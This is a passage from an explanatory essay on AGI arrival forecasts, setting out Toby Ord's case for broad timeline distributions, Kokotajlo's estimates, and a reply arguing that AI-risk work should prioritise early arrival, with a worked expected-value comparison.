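The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should respond to this disagreement with a broad probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. Many intelligent people have looked at the same evidence and reached different conclusions, so anyone confident of a narrow range of dates has to think most of the others are mistaken. Ord doubts that anybody is in a position to judge that.

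He adds that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and his median was 2030. But he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Ord's own distribution is broader. He forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a one-in-five chance within five years.

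Ord's argument is persuasive against anyone who is nearly certain of a date, but disagreement alone doesn't determine how broad a forecast should be. Some people who disagree haven't looked at the latest evidence, and some use different definitions. Kokotajlo had good reasons to narrow his forecast when METR published new data in November. Yet that revision also supports Ord's argument, because a forecaster whose dates change so much in a few months should expect them to change again.

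In a reply to Ord, one writer accepts much of his reasoning for a broad forecast but argues that most people working on AI risk should concentrate on early dates. The writer's reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that a world like today's is easier to plan for, and that an early arrival would probably be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare. The writer also thinks that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AGI comes early.

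This argument can hold even if AGI is unlikely to arrive early. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within five years, and that preparation is worth five times as much if it does. Preparing for early arrival then has an expected value of 1 (0.2 × 5), compared with 0.8 (0.8 × 1) for preparing for later arrival. If preparation were worth only three times as much, preparing for early arrival would have the lower expected value, at 0.6 compared with 0.8.

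Ord agrees that governments and universities should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already specialize in AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field or training students, whose benefits can grow for decades. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has only a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. The disagreement is mostly about which work does the most good, and someone could agree with the reply and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2035.
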